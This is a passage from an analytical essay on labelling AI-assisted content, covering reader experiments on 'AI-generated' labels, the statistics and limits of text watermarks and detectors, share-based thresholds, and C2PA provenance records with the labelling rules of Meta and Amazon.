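*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, from two experiments with 4,976 participants. In the first, Americans rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Labelling the AI headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. True headlines lost about as much as false ones, and headlines written by journalists lost a similar amount when they carried the label. Labelling headlines as "false" lowered ratings about three times as much.

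In the second experiment, with Americans and Britons, some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated":

- Weak: a journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- Medium: a journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- Strong: AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Without a definition, the label lowered ratings by about 0.10 points, close to the 0.08-point drop under the strong definition. It had no significant effect under the weak and medium definitions. Participants who got no definition therefore reacted as if AI had done everything.

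The medium definition nearly fits the news article (B), and the weak one would fit the essay (A) if it appeared in a newspaper. Labelling either of them "AI-generated" without explanation would correct readers who assumed no AI was involved, but it would also encourage them to think, wrongly, that no person was involved.

The effect is small, though, and the misunderstanding is only partial. When Altay and Gilardi asked people directly what the label means, average agreement on a seven-point scale was 5.1 for "AI wrote the whole article" and 4.8 for lesser uses, such as writing a first draft. The label is perhaps better described as ambiguous, with many readers leaning towards the most extreme meaning.

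This evidence is useful but incomplete for a court asking whether "AI-generated" is purely factual. It shows that readers respond to the bare label as they would to a false description of the article (B), but not how many individual readers are misled, because the researchers compared average ratings.

### Does a little AI matter less than a lot?

A share test makes sense only if readers object more as AI's share of the work grows. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with 261 Japanese readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Each reader read a text, rated its fictitious author, was told that AI had "generated or edited" a certain percentage of it, and rated the author again. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the interface highlighted the sentences attributed to AI. AI had in fact written every text, so the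 researchers could vary the stated share without changing the writing.

Readers' ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, likability and goodwill fell as the percentage rose. This supports the idea behind a share test but does not establish a threshold. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings, which can show a decline but not whether readers begin to object at a particular point.

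The kind of text also mattered. Readers judged AI use most harshly in personal letters and messages, where they doubted the writer's sincerity. One participant, told that AI's share of an apology letter was 10%, objected to using it "even just a little". Another was told the same about instructions for industrial equipment and did not change their opinion. Any disclosure threshold above 10% would exempt both texts, although the first reader would have wanted to know.

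Nakano's phrase "generated or edited" also combines the two kinds of work that the substantial-change test separates. A reader who saw 30% of the sentences highlighted could not tell whether AI had written them or only corrected their grammar. A better experiment for a legislator would hold the percentage constant and vary what the AI did.

Raj and colleagues came closer to that in two experiments, with 1,799 and 856 participants. They described some stories as written by AI and others as written by a person who used AI as a tool. Both descriptions made a story less appealing than one described as written by a person alone, with no significant difference between the two. The novelist (E) may therefore gain little from replacing "AI-generated" with "AI-assisted", even if the second label is fairer.

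This may not apply to the writer of the essay (A). Participants in the second of these experiments learned that a person had used AI in generating the story, which suggests much more than correction. The penalty is hard to find in studies where researchers specifically described light editing. It disappeared for headlines under Altay and Gilardi's weak definition. Akpinar's readers preferred the edited summaries, but these readers had all used language models and may be more relaxed about editing than the general public.

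A vaguer disclosure seems riskier. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell even among participants who already suspected AI use. This suggests that a second-language writer would do better to disclose "AI corrected the grammar" than "written with AI", although the inference draws on separate experiments, and no single experiment compared the two.

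### Does more detail solve the problem?

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer label helps if a bare one leads readers to assume too much. They ran the study in a laboratory with 40 news readers, using articles that involved either small AI edits or substantial AI writing. Participants saw no disclosure, a single line, or a paragraph with a list of the AI's tasks, a statement that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

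Only the paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust scores and subscriptions to the fictional news outlet. The one-line disclosure left both roughly unchanged. More readers asked to see an article's source with the one-line disclosure, but the increase was smaller than with the paragraph. More AI involvement often led to more source-checking and fewer subscriptions, but trust scores hardly differed.

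This seems to contradict Altay and Gilardi, whose explanations removed the penalty, but Prajod's one-line disclosures already gave readers some idea of the AI's role, for example that it had largely generated the article, so they had less reason to assume the worst. The paragraph then added tasks they might not have thought of, such as AI suggestions for fact-checking, and the researchers told participants to read it before the article. The study had only 40 participants, so its result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that detail generally backfires.

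Lower trust is not necessarily a failure either. If readers had trusted an AI-written article too much, the paragraph brought their trust closer to what was warranted. Researchers cannot distinguish that from unfair suspicion with a questionnaire about trust alone. They would also need to know how reliable the articles were, or ask readers what they thought the AI had done.

About two-thirds of Prajod's participants preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it lowered trust. Most of those who preferred the single line wanted the option to see more details. A short label with an expandable explanation would serve both groups, and Meta's "AI info" label already works this way. This design would suit a web page better than a printed photograph or a song on the radio.

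### Does unlabelled work look more human than it is?

Google and Senator Becker both argued that labelling some content makes the rest look authentic. An older finding about fact-checks supports them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts that people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning, even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label.

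The evidence is mixed on whether AI labels affect how people judge unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment. In two of their three groups, Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled only half of the AI images, and participants in those groups found the unlabelled images slightly more authentic. The increase was 0.06 standard deviations, about a fifth of the labels' direct effect.

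Part of that increase was justified. Among the unlabelled images, real photographs gained credibility, while the smaller gain for AI images was not statistically significant. The study was too small to establish that the two gains differ. If they do, partial labelling would mostly help people trust real pictures.

Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even a small unearned gain in credibility could matter on a platform with millions of unlabelled fakes. It would also add to the honest photographer's disadvantage, because someone who hid the fact that a scene was fabricated would gain a little credibility as well as avoid the label's penalty.

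People who disclose AI use can also lose more trust when their work appears alongside human-written work. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read the same human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to AI or to a human. They trusted the "AI" profiles less only when they believed they were seeing both kinds. Almost every bookshop and news site now has both kinds of work, so a rule that labels only some works draws attention to a contrast that people might otherwise have ignored.

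However, saying nothing about AI use does not always protect a writer from suspicion. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar's readers speculated about the origin of summaries that had no disclosure, while a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trustworthiness. In fields where everyone already suspects AI use, a precise statement may hurt a writer less than the suspicion does.

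Some of Nakano's participants reacted warmly when they were told that a text was 0% AI, and several then thought more highly of the author. The researchers compare this to the premium on handmade goods. All of these texts came from AI, so the participants were admiring human effort that never happened. Evidently, a false "human-written" label can mislead people in a way that labeling AI work would not prevent.

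### Which uses do people want disclosed?

According to surveys, people think most uses of AI in articles should be labelled. Altay and Gilardi asked people when a headline should carry an AI label, listing uses that ranged from improving the style to writing the whole article. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 5.8 for labelling articles written entirely by AI and about 5.1 for labelling most of the other uses, which is still above the neutral point of 4.

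People therefore want one label to cover many uses of AI, but tend to take it to mean the most extreme use. If a newspaper did as readers asked and put "AI-generated" on every article that AI had polished, it would mislead many of the people who wanted the label.

Readers also want to know a text's origin where EU law does not require a label. *More Human or More AI?* cites research in which readers asked for disclosure even when a person had reviewed the text, a situation exempt under the human-responsibility test. The exemption therefore can't be justified by claiming that readers stop caring about AI once an editor has checked the facts.

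Respondents can easily agree that publishers should disclose more when the question does not mention longer notices or the many labels that readers would then have to interpret. Around 60% of participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment expected the labels to make them believe or share the headlines less. This suggests they wanted the label partly as a warning, which is a different purpose from showing how a text was produced.

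Writers have their own view of what needs disclosing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers suggesting that some don't disclose AI use because they consider it appropriate or because it has become normal. Fang and colleagues found a similar gap between writers and readers. Leaving the decision to each writer would probably produce fewer disclosures than readers want.

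### What would one label do to the five works?

The evidence is strongest against labelling the article (B) only "AI-generated", because Altay and Gilardi tested almost the same division of labour. A longer label that names the reporter, the AI and the editor might still somewhat reduce trust in the newspaper, as in Prajod's laboratory study, but readers would be reacting to how the article was made.

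For the essay (A), the same label would be worse than no label in most settings. Without it, readers would wrongly assume that the writer had no help from software, but the experiments on edited text suggest that few would mind. With the label, readers would probably overestimate how much the AI contributed and might doubt claims that the writer had worked out alone.

The photograph (C) needs a label that tells viewers what AI changed without making them doubt that the protest happened, such as "AI removed one person from this picture." "AI-generated" and "edited" both leave viewers to guess whether it happened. None of these experiments tested such a specific label on a genuine photograph, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

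None of these studies used a song, so the findings on fiction are only a rough guide to the song (D). If listeners value a human voice for its authenticity, as readers value a human storyteller, the label "AI voice" would lower their opinion of the recording, but the songwriters would still get credit for the words and melody. The experiments suggest that readers would think less of the novel (E) if its label mentioned AI drafting at all, however much the author rewrote. But the participants read short samples by strangers, and a novelist's reputation and loyal readers may soften the effect.

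All of this could change as people get used to AI. Raj and colleagues finished their experiments in June 2024 and leave open whether the penalty will last. Nakano's more AI-literate readers were more tolerant, which suggests that familiarity increases tolerance, although people who like AI may also learn more about it. In the German experiment of 2025, however, "AI-generated" reduced belief by about twice as much as in the American experiment of 2023. The two experiments differed in country, images and questions, so they do not establish a trend. The German participants were also Instagram users with an average age of 31, and most were highly educated.

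The effect of repetition is harder to test in a short online survey. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single post, and some still missed the label. The researchers warn that labels may lose their effect when people see them repeatedly. Under an any-use test, readers would see the label on most of the pages they open, and no experiment in this section shows what they would take it to mean after a year.

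## Can detectors and watermarks measure a machine's share?

Readers would see fewer labels under a share test than under an any-use test, but someone would have to work out the AI's share of each work. Two kinds of software might help. Watermark detectors check for a pattern that a provider has built into its system's output. Other detectors estimate from the wording alone whether a text resembles AI writing. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, an explainer for IBM, suggests that the strength of Anthropic's watermark in a passage may show "how much" someone used Claude as well as whether they did. The statistics behind watermarks give little support to that idea.

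### How a watermark test works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the watermarking scheme that is easiest to calculate with. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token, the software uses the previous token and a fixed rule to split the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes every green token somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice, because several words would usually fit. Where only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the model produces it whichever list it is on, so predictable text carries little signal.

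Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens, even without access to the model. The test compares that count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number that are green, and γ (gamma) is the proportion of the vocabulary on each green list. A person writing without the rule picks green tokens about as often as expected by chance, so human text should contain about γT of them. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically varies from γT by chance. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

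In one of Kirchenbauer's examples, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, where chance would give nine, and z was 7.4. The researchers suggested treating a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. That estimate is a little too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives than the formula predicts, because the formula only approximates how green tokens are distributed.

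### One score, three different shares

Suppose γ is 0.5, 75% of an AI's tokens are green, and 50% of a person's are. The table shows the expected results for three texts.

| Text | Green tokens (G) | Expected by chance (γT) | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all by AI | 150 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 800 tokens, half by AI | 500 | 400 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 5,000 tokens, one-fifth by AI | 2,750 | 2,500 | 35.4 | 7.1 |

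In the second text, for instance, 300 of the AI's 400 tokens are green, and so are 200 of the person's 400. All three texts get the same score, although the AI's share ranges from a fifth of the text to all of it.

With these figures the formula reduces to z = s√T/2, where s is the AI's share and T is the text's length in tokens. The score measures how strong the evidence is that AI was involved, and it rises with both share and length. A text four times as long needs only half the share to reach the same score. A fixed cut-off of 4 therefore corresponds to a different share at each length. On average, a text reaches it when AI wrote 57% of 200 tokens, 28% of 800 or 11% of 5,000.

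Correcting for length requires the token count, which anyone can get, and the 75% figure, which the example assumed. In real text, that figure depends on how much choice the model had at each word. In the 5,000-token text, where 55% of tokens are green, AI could have written a fifth of the text with plenty of choice, or all of it on a factual subject where the watermark rarely had any effect.

*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable for green-list watermarks if the tester doesn't know the model's word probabilities. It also shows that some other watermarks avoid the ambiguity by giving each token a value on a continuous scale instead of marking it green or red. The spread of these values can help distinguish a few strong signals from many weak ones.

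Even a good estimate of this kind gives the proportion of places where the watermark survives, which is not quite the AI's share. Each place depends on several neighbouring tokens. If the watermarking rule uses the four preceding tokens, correcting one word can disturb the signal in five places, so the estimate will tend to understate how many of the AI's words remain.

Chance also adds error to the estimate. In the worked example, even if the tester knew every rate exactly, the estimated share for an 800-token article would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. For 5,000 tokens, the margin would be about 6 points. A regulator could hardly enforce a 10% limit on a short news article with a 14-point margin of error.

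Detecting a watermark is much easier than estimating how much of a text the AI wrote. In simulations for *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026), edits left an average of 28% to 35% of the watermark intact, yet the test still detected the watermark in 88% to 98% of the documents. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the AI wrote most of a text.

### The watermarks in use in 2026

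Google has watermarked text in its Gemini apps since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. Text from the Gemini API also carries the watermark, according to a correction in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* on Google's developer forum. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI followed in October 2026 with a watermark called textGrain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing it first for users in the EU.

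SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and uses a secret key to assign each one a number, and candidates with higher numbers tend to win. A simple detector averages the numbers across the text. Like the proportion of green tokens, this average depends on both how much of the text the AI wrote and how much choice it had among possible next tokens.

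Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. Set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector recognised 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than guessing on computer code. AI had written all of these passages, so reading a negative result as "0% AI" would have been completely wrong for most of the 200-token prose passages.

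The companies' own systems may perform better, but outsiders cannot check because no company has disclosed how it calibrates its detector. Few published error rates cover human text that a model has edited, which is the case that matters most for the essay (A). Google's public detector returns "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain", rather than an estimate of the machine's share.

OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken its watermark, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. A mathematical analysis, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), describes how much of the watermark must survive for detection. When the model has plenty of choice, this proportion shrinks roughly with the square root of the text's length, as in the worked example. When the text is predictable, textGrain needs a larger proportion to survive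 than some rival schemes do.

Each company's key also detects only that company's watermark. If a reporter drafts half of an article with Claude and half with ChatGPT, Anthropic's detector can at best find one half and OpenAI's the other. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the providers have no shared way to check such a text. Neither detector would flag passages from a model without a watermark.

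### Detectors built for edited text

Detectors that work without a key could in principle cover every model, but most were designed to sort texts into human and AI. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, showed that this suits blended work badly. They had five language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees, producing a dataset of about 14,700 samples, and ran twelve detectors on it.

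Detectors often flagged text that AI had only lightly polished. One called GLTR flagged 7% of the untouched texts but 41% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. Among commercial products, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts after equally small edits by an older model, Llama 2, while Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%.

Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts detectors flagged. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of the texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polishing model was instructed to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was instructed to change 75%. The choice of polishing model mattered more. On average, detectors flagged 46% of the texts polished by Llama 2 but only 23% of those polished by the newer DeepSeek-V3, so two writers who asked for the same amount of help could get different verdicts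 because they used different models.

Saha and Feizi call it a false positive when a detector flags text that AI has only lightly polished. Under an any-use test, the flag would be correct because AI did change the text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that detection researchers often set their own criteria for AI-generated text, sometimes without stating them. An error rate is therefore useful to a legislator only if the researchers defined AI-generated text the same way the law does.

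*EditLens*, by Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), addresses the problem more directly by estimating how much AI changed a text. The researchers, most of them from the detection company Pangram Labs, collected human reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022. They had three language models edit these texts using 303 instructions, which ranged from correcting mistakes to rewriting the text completely. A program measured the distance between each original and its edited version, and the researchers trained EditLens on 60,000 texts to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

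EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of the test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for the best rival, GPTZero. It did somewhat worse on business emails, which were not in its training data, and on text from a new language model. In a separate test on the writing assistant Grammarly, it gave the lowest scores to texts produced with the command "Fix any mistakes" and the highest to those produced with "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed". That order fits the EU's guidelines, which exempt corrections from marking but not summaries.

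EditLens might help someone apply a substantial-change test. Its score estimates the distance between the original text and the AI-edited version, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that AI wrote 30% of the text. The score also depends on how the researchers define distance. One of their two measures ignores deletions, so it would register no change if an AI system cut every counter-argument from an essay. The other compares the overall meaning of the two versions and treats very small differences as no AI editing. The difference made by inserting "not" into a long article might well fall below that limit.

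Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain in *MixDetect* why one number is not enough. They define the total amount of editing as the proportion of words affected multiplied by the average strength of the changes. The total is 0.08 if AI lightly adjusts 80% of the words, at a strength of 0.1, and also if it replaces 10% of the words with something quite different, at a strength of 0.8. The first text could be the corrected essay (A), while the second might contain a conclusion the writer never reached. *MixDetect* reports the proportion and the strength separately.

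### Can software find the AI's passages?

MixDetect also estimates which words AI edited. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, it scores the edited one higher about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to show roughly where the editing was heavy, but not to prove that AI changed a particular word. Its estimates of how strongly AI changed each word are weaker, correlating at only 0.38 with the measured changes.

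Whether the AI's part of a text can be located depends on how the person and the AI worked together. Thai and colleagues distinguish texts in which each passage has one author from texts in which editing has entangled human and AI writing. If a reporter writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, there is a boundary to find. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) searches for such boundaries, and its mathematical guarantees assume that each segment is wholly human or wholly AI. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) works at the level of single tokens, for cases where human and AI writing alternate within a sentence. It suggests that an editor could then concentrate on checking the AI's passages for invented facts.

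If an AI system paraphrases a paragraph that a person wrote, there is no boundary between the person's text and the machine's, so even accurate software would give the wrong answer by assigning each word to one author. Watermarks have a similar limit. The method in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) looks for tokens whose watermark has survived editing, but these tokens do not show whose ideas they express.

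Some researchers therefore classify the idea and the wording separately. *D2C-Routing* (2026) uses four classes, based on whether a person or an AI supplied the content and whether a person or an AI worded it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) similarly distinguishes a text's creator from its editor. The news article (B) would be human content in AI wording. Much of the novel (E) could be AI content in human wording, although the human outline complicates this. These classes describe blended work better than a percentage does, but software has to infer them from the finished text. That is hard if the AI only edited the text, because AI editors leave no consistent style, according to the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).

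Vocabulary gives some clues to AI editing. In the same study, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. But courses in academic English also teach such linking words, so a diligent student might use them without AI.

### Errors that affect second-language writers

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which early detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders.

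A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), suggests that the result now depends mainly on the detector. It used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, along with versions corrected by human editors. Both came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. The manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 predate the wide use of chatbots, so a detector that labelled one of them AI-generated was almost certainly wrong. The false-positive rate on these manuscripts was close to zero for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93% for a detector based on RoBERTa and 100% for a simple statistical method.

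The researchers used every detector with its standard settings, so better-chosen cut-offs might have reduced the highest false-positive rates. They also had no comparison group of native speakers, so they could not tell how much of the problem is specific to second-language writing. They did find that human correction can change a detector's verdict. After professional editing, which did not change anyone's share of the ideas, false positives rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 17% to 8% for another detector, MAGE.

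Text length may also matter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is plausible because short texts give any detector less to analyze.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that these error rates do not apply to watermarks, because a watermark detector checks for a key rather than for simple vocabulary. The writer of the essay (A) is therefore much less likely to face a false accusation from a watermark test. But OpenAI raised a different concern in 2024, that non-native speakers rely more on AI for writing help. A watermark detector could correctly find that the essay had passed through an AI system, and a teacher could wrongly conclude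 that the system had written it.

### Photographs and recordings

OpenAI also puts SynthID watermarks in images and, since July 2026, in audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The image watermark is part of the picture, and OpenAI expects it to survive some edits, but that does not make it a precise measure of the machine's share.

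Suppose someone removes the passer-by from the photograph (C) with a tool that generates a whole new image and watermarks all of it. A detector would return the same result for this picture as for one of a wholly invented protest, even though a camera recorded almost everything in it. OpenAI notes that watermarks generally provide less context than provenance metadata.

Software could locate the edit if the tool watermarked only the pixels it generated and the detector examined small areas separately. Anyone who has the original photograph can also locate the edit without a watermark, by comparing the two versions. A viewer who sees only the published picture normally has neither option.

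Audio can be divided by time in the same way, so a detector that examined short sections could find one synthetic sentence in a real interview. This would help less with the song (D), where the AI voice and the instruments play at the same time. The detector might find a watermark in every verse without showing that only the voice came from AI. A producer who still has the separate tracks could show which one did.

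### A percentage of what?

Li and colleagues suggest that legal briefs and academic papers might have to keep AI-generated content below 10%, while homework could be allowed 50%. Even with a perfect detector, no one could apply these limits without first deciding what to count.

Counting changed pixels can mislead, as the photograph (C) shows. In a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a passer-by who occupies an area of 200 by 600 makes up 1% of the image. Removing the only counter-protester, if they were the same size, would therefore fall well under a 10% limit. AI noise reduction, which can alter nearly every pixel, would exceed that limit, although the EU's guidelines treat it as standard editing.

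For text, the likely units are words, ideas and labour, and they can give very different answers. Suppose the novel (E) starts as the author's short outline, which an AI system turns into a draft of 80,000 words. The author then spends 500 hours rewriting it. The finished book is also 80,000 words long and keeps 4,000 of the AI's words. Of its 50 scenes, 20 come from the outline and the AI invented the other 30.

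| What somebody counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Words in the finished book | 5% |
| Scenes | 60% |
| Words written across both versions | 51% |
| Working time | Under 1% |

Whether the limit is 10% or 50%, the novel needs a disclosure by the figures in the second and third rows but not by those in the first and last. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who cares about style will want the first figure, while one who admires the plot will want the second and might feel misled by "5% AI".

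A watermark test would not settle the matter. If the 4,000 surviving words were in unbroken passages and the book had about 100,000 tokens, the rates from the worked example would give a z of about 7.9, which is higher than the score for the 200-token text that AI wrote alone. The test also would not detect the 30 scenes, because the author has retold them in new words.

When a writer pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for corrections, the chatbot usually returns the whole text. Strictly speaking, AI has produced 100% of the words in the new version, yet it may have changed only 3% of them. A rule based on AI's share of the words would also have to specify which figure to use (A).

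*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring the person's share instead of the machine's. That may suit questions of originality better, but legislators would still have to decide what counts as a contribution.

A percentage also depends on the document's length. The same AI-written paragraph could be half of a short letter or a tiny part of a long report. But if that paragraph is the report's summary, it may be the only part most people read.

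A law could avoid some of this by specifying one narrow measure, such as the proportion of published words that come unchanged from an AI draft. This would measure authorship imperfectly, but two people could calculate it and get the same answer. They would need the draft, because no detector can reconstruct it from the published text.

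## Can declarations and editing records draw the line?

A detector has to infer a work's history from the finished version. That inference is unnecessary if software records each change as somebody makes it, or if the people involved declare what they did.

### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely used standard for provenance metadata. It calls the records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for developers, explains how software builds one:

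1. The software collects statements about the file, called assertions, such as which program made it and what edits followed.
2. One assertion contains a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the file's data. Changing the data changes the code.
3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key.
4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature together as a "manifest", either inside the file or separately.

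If somebody alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. If they edit it with a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one, so the records form a chain. The signature identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the statements since they were signed, but it doesn't prove that they were true.

Each manifest starts with an action, either "created" or "opened", and later actions describe the edits. The software also uses a vocabulary from the media-standards body IPTC to state where the content came from. These are the most relevant terms:

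| Source type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | A real scene recorded by a camera |
| Human edits | Corrections or enhancements that people made with non-generative tools |
| Algorithmically altered | Changes such as sharpening that leave the main content alone |
| Composite with trained algorithmic media | Existing material that a generative model corrected or added to |
| Composite with synthetic elements | A mixture of several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
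| Trained algorithmic media | Content that a model made without using existing media as its main input |

The fourth type is the right one for the photograph with the passer-by removed (C). IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that the older composite term was too general for pictures in which AI fills a gap or extends the scene beyond its edges.

None of the types in the IPTC vocabulary depends on the machine's share of the work, and none covers deception. IPTC left out the term "deepfake" because the vocabulary describes how somebody made a file, not what they intended. A regulator who applies a false-appearance test can use the record as evidence but still has to judge what viewers would believe.

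### From the camera to the newspaper

Suppose the photographer's camera supports C2PA. It creates the first manifest, classifies the picture as a digital capture and signs the claim. The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program, which links its own manifest to the camera's and records the crop. C2PA's implementation guidance gives a similar example, in which a newspaper's media desk crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. California treats cropping as too minor to need a mark, but the editing program's manifest still records it.

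Next, an AI tool removes the passer-by. C2PA's guide for developers includes an almost identical edit, the removal of a tree from a background. The example record gives the composite source type, the position of the 415-by-390-pixel rectangle the AI edited, and a note that the original showed a tree. A news site could use this record to outline the altered area.

The outline and the note are both optional, because some editing tools can't record them. Even a complete record may not show that the person removed from the photo was the only counter-protester. The tool has no information about this, and a photographer who wants to mislead people will not add it.

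Other information can be lost too. If the camera doesn't support C2PA, the record starts when the editing program opens the file, and checking software reports the origin as unknown. A program may also shorten or summarise the earlier history. A screenshot of the published photograph is a new file with no record.

Software can also misread a complete record, and C2PA's own examples make this more likely. In one, a program opens an existing picture, enhances it with generative AI and labels that action "trained algorithmic media", a type meant for content made entirely by AI. The tree removal gets the composite type instead. Two companies could therefore follow C2PA's examples for the same edit to the photograph (C) and record different source types. The chain would still show that both tools had opened an existing picture, but a platform that checked only the source type would miss this.

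The reverse error is possible when a person retouches an AI-generated picture, because the latest edit is human and the AI origin appears only earlier in the chain. A program that reads the whole chain can show the order of events, which none of the EU's three icons can do.

### How Meta labelled photographers' small edits

A platform can turn accurate metadata into a misleading label, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did in 2024. Its systems looked for signs of AI in uploaded files and added the words "Made with AI". Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. Meta explained that retouching tools were adding the same industry signals as image generators.

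Those signals correctly showed that the photographers had used AI, but Meta's label wrongly described the photographs as "made" with AI. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. This removed the false statement, but the new label gave viewers less information and still appeared on lightly edited photographs.

Meta addressed that with a second change in September 2024. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) quotes Meta's aim of making the labels "better reflect the extent of AI used". Meta says that under the current rule, a post gets a visible "AI info" label if the signals show that AI created the content. If they show only that AI modified it, viewers have to open the post's menu to find out.

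For the photograph (C), this is an improvement if the passer-by was a stray pedestrian. But Meta's rule depends on how the file was made, so a picture edited to remove the only counter-protester would get the same discreet notice.

Meta separately requires users to label photorealistic video and realistic audio that they created or altered digitally, with or without AI, and may penalise those who don't. The requirement does not cover still images, so the photographer does not have to declare anything. The producer of the song with an AI voice (D) must label it, because Meta's examples include a song with AI-generated vocals.

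Meta has separate rules for advertisements. It does not label small changes that advertisers make with its AI tools, such as resizing or colour correction. For more substantial changes, it puts a notice in the menu, or next to the word "Sponsored" if the picture contains a photorealistic AI-generated person.

### What authors must tell Amazon

Amazon relies on declarations from authors who publish books through its Kindle Direct Publishing service. Its *Content Guidelines* require them to report AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI-assisted content. Content that an AI tool created remains AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and AI then corrected or improved it, or if AI suggested ideas and the author did the writing.

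This means authors need to remember who wrote the first draft. That is easier to answer than how much the AI changed, but the rule can treat nearly identical books differently. The novelist must declare the novel (E) as AI-generated even after replacing 95% of the draft's words. If the AI had only proposed the plot and the novelist had written every draft, no declaration would be necessary.

Amazon's disclosure rule covers AI translation, but the EU's marking rule exempts it. Amazon's choice makes sense for a bookshop, because a reader who buys a translated novel is paying partly for the translator's prose.

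Authors make the declaration to Amazon, and the guidelines do not require a notice to readers, so outsiders cannot count the declarations to estimate compliance. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon issues new AI guidelines for its KDP platform* reported the rule's introduction in 2023. Amazon enforces its content guidelines with automated tools and human reviewers, and it can ask for more information or remove a book. It does not explain how a reviewer would recognise that a novel rewritten by a person began as an AI draft.

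### YouTube's rule for realistic content

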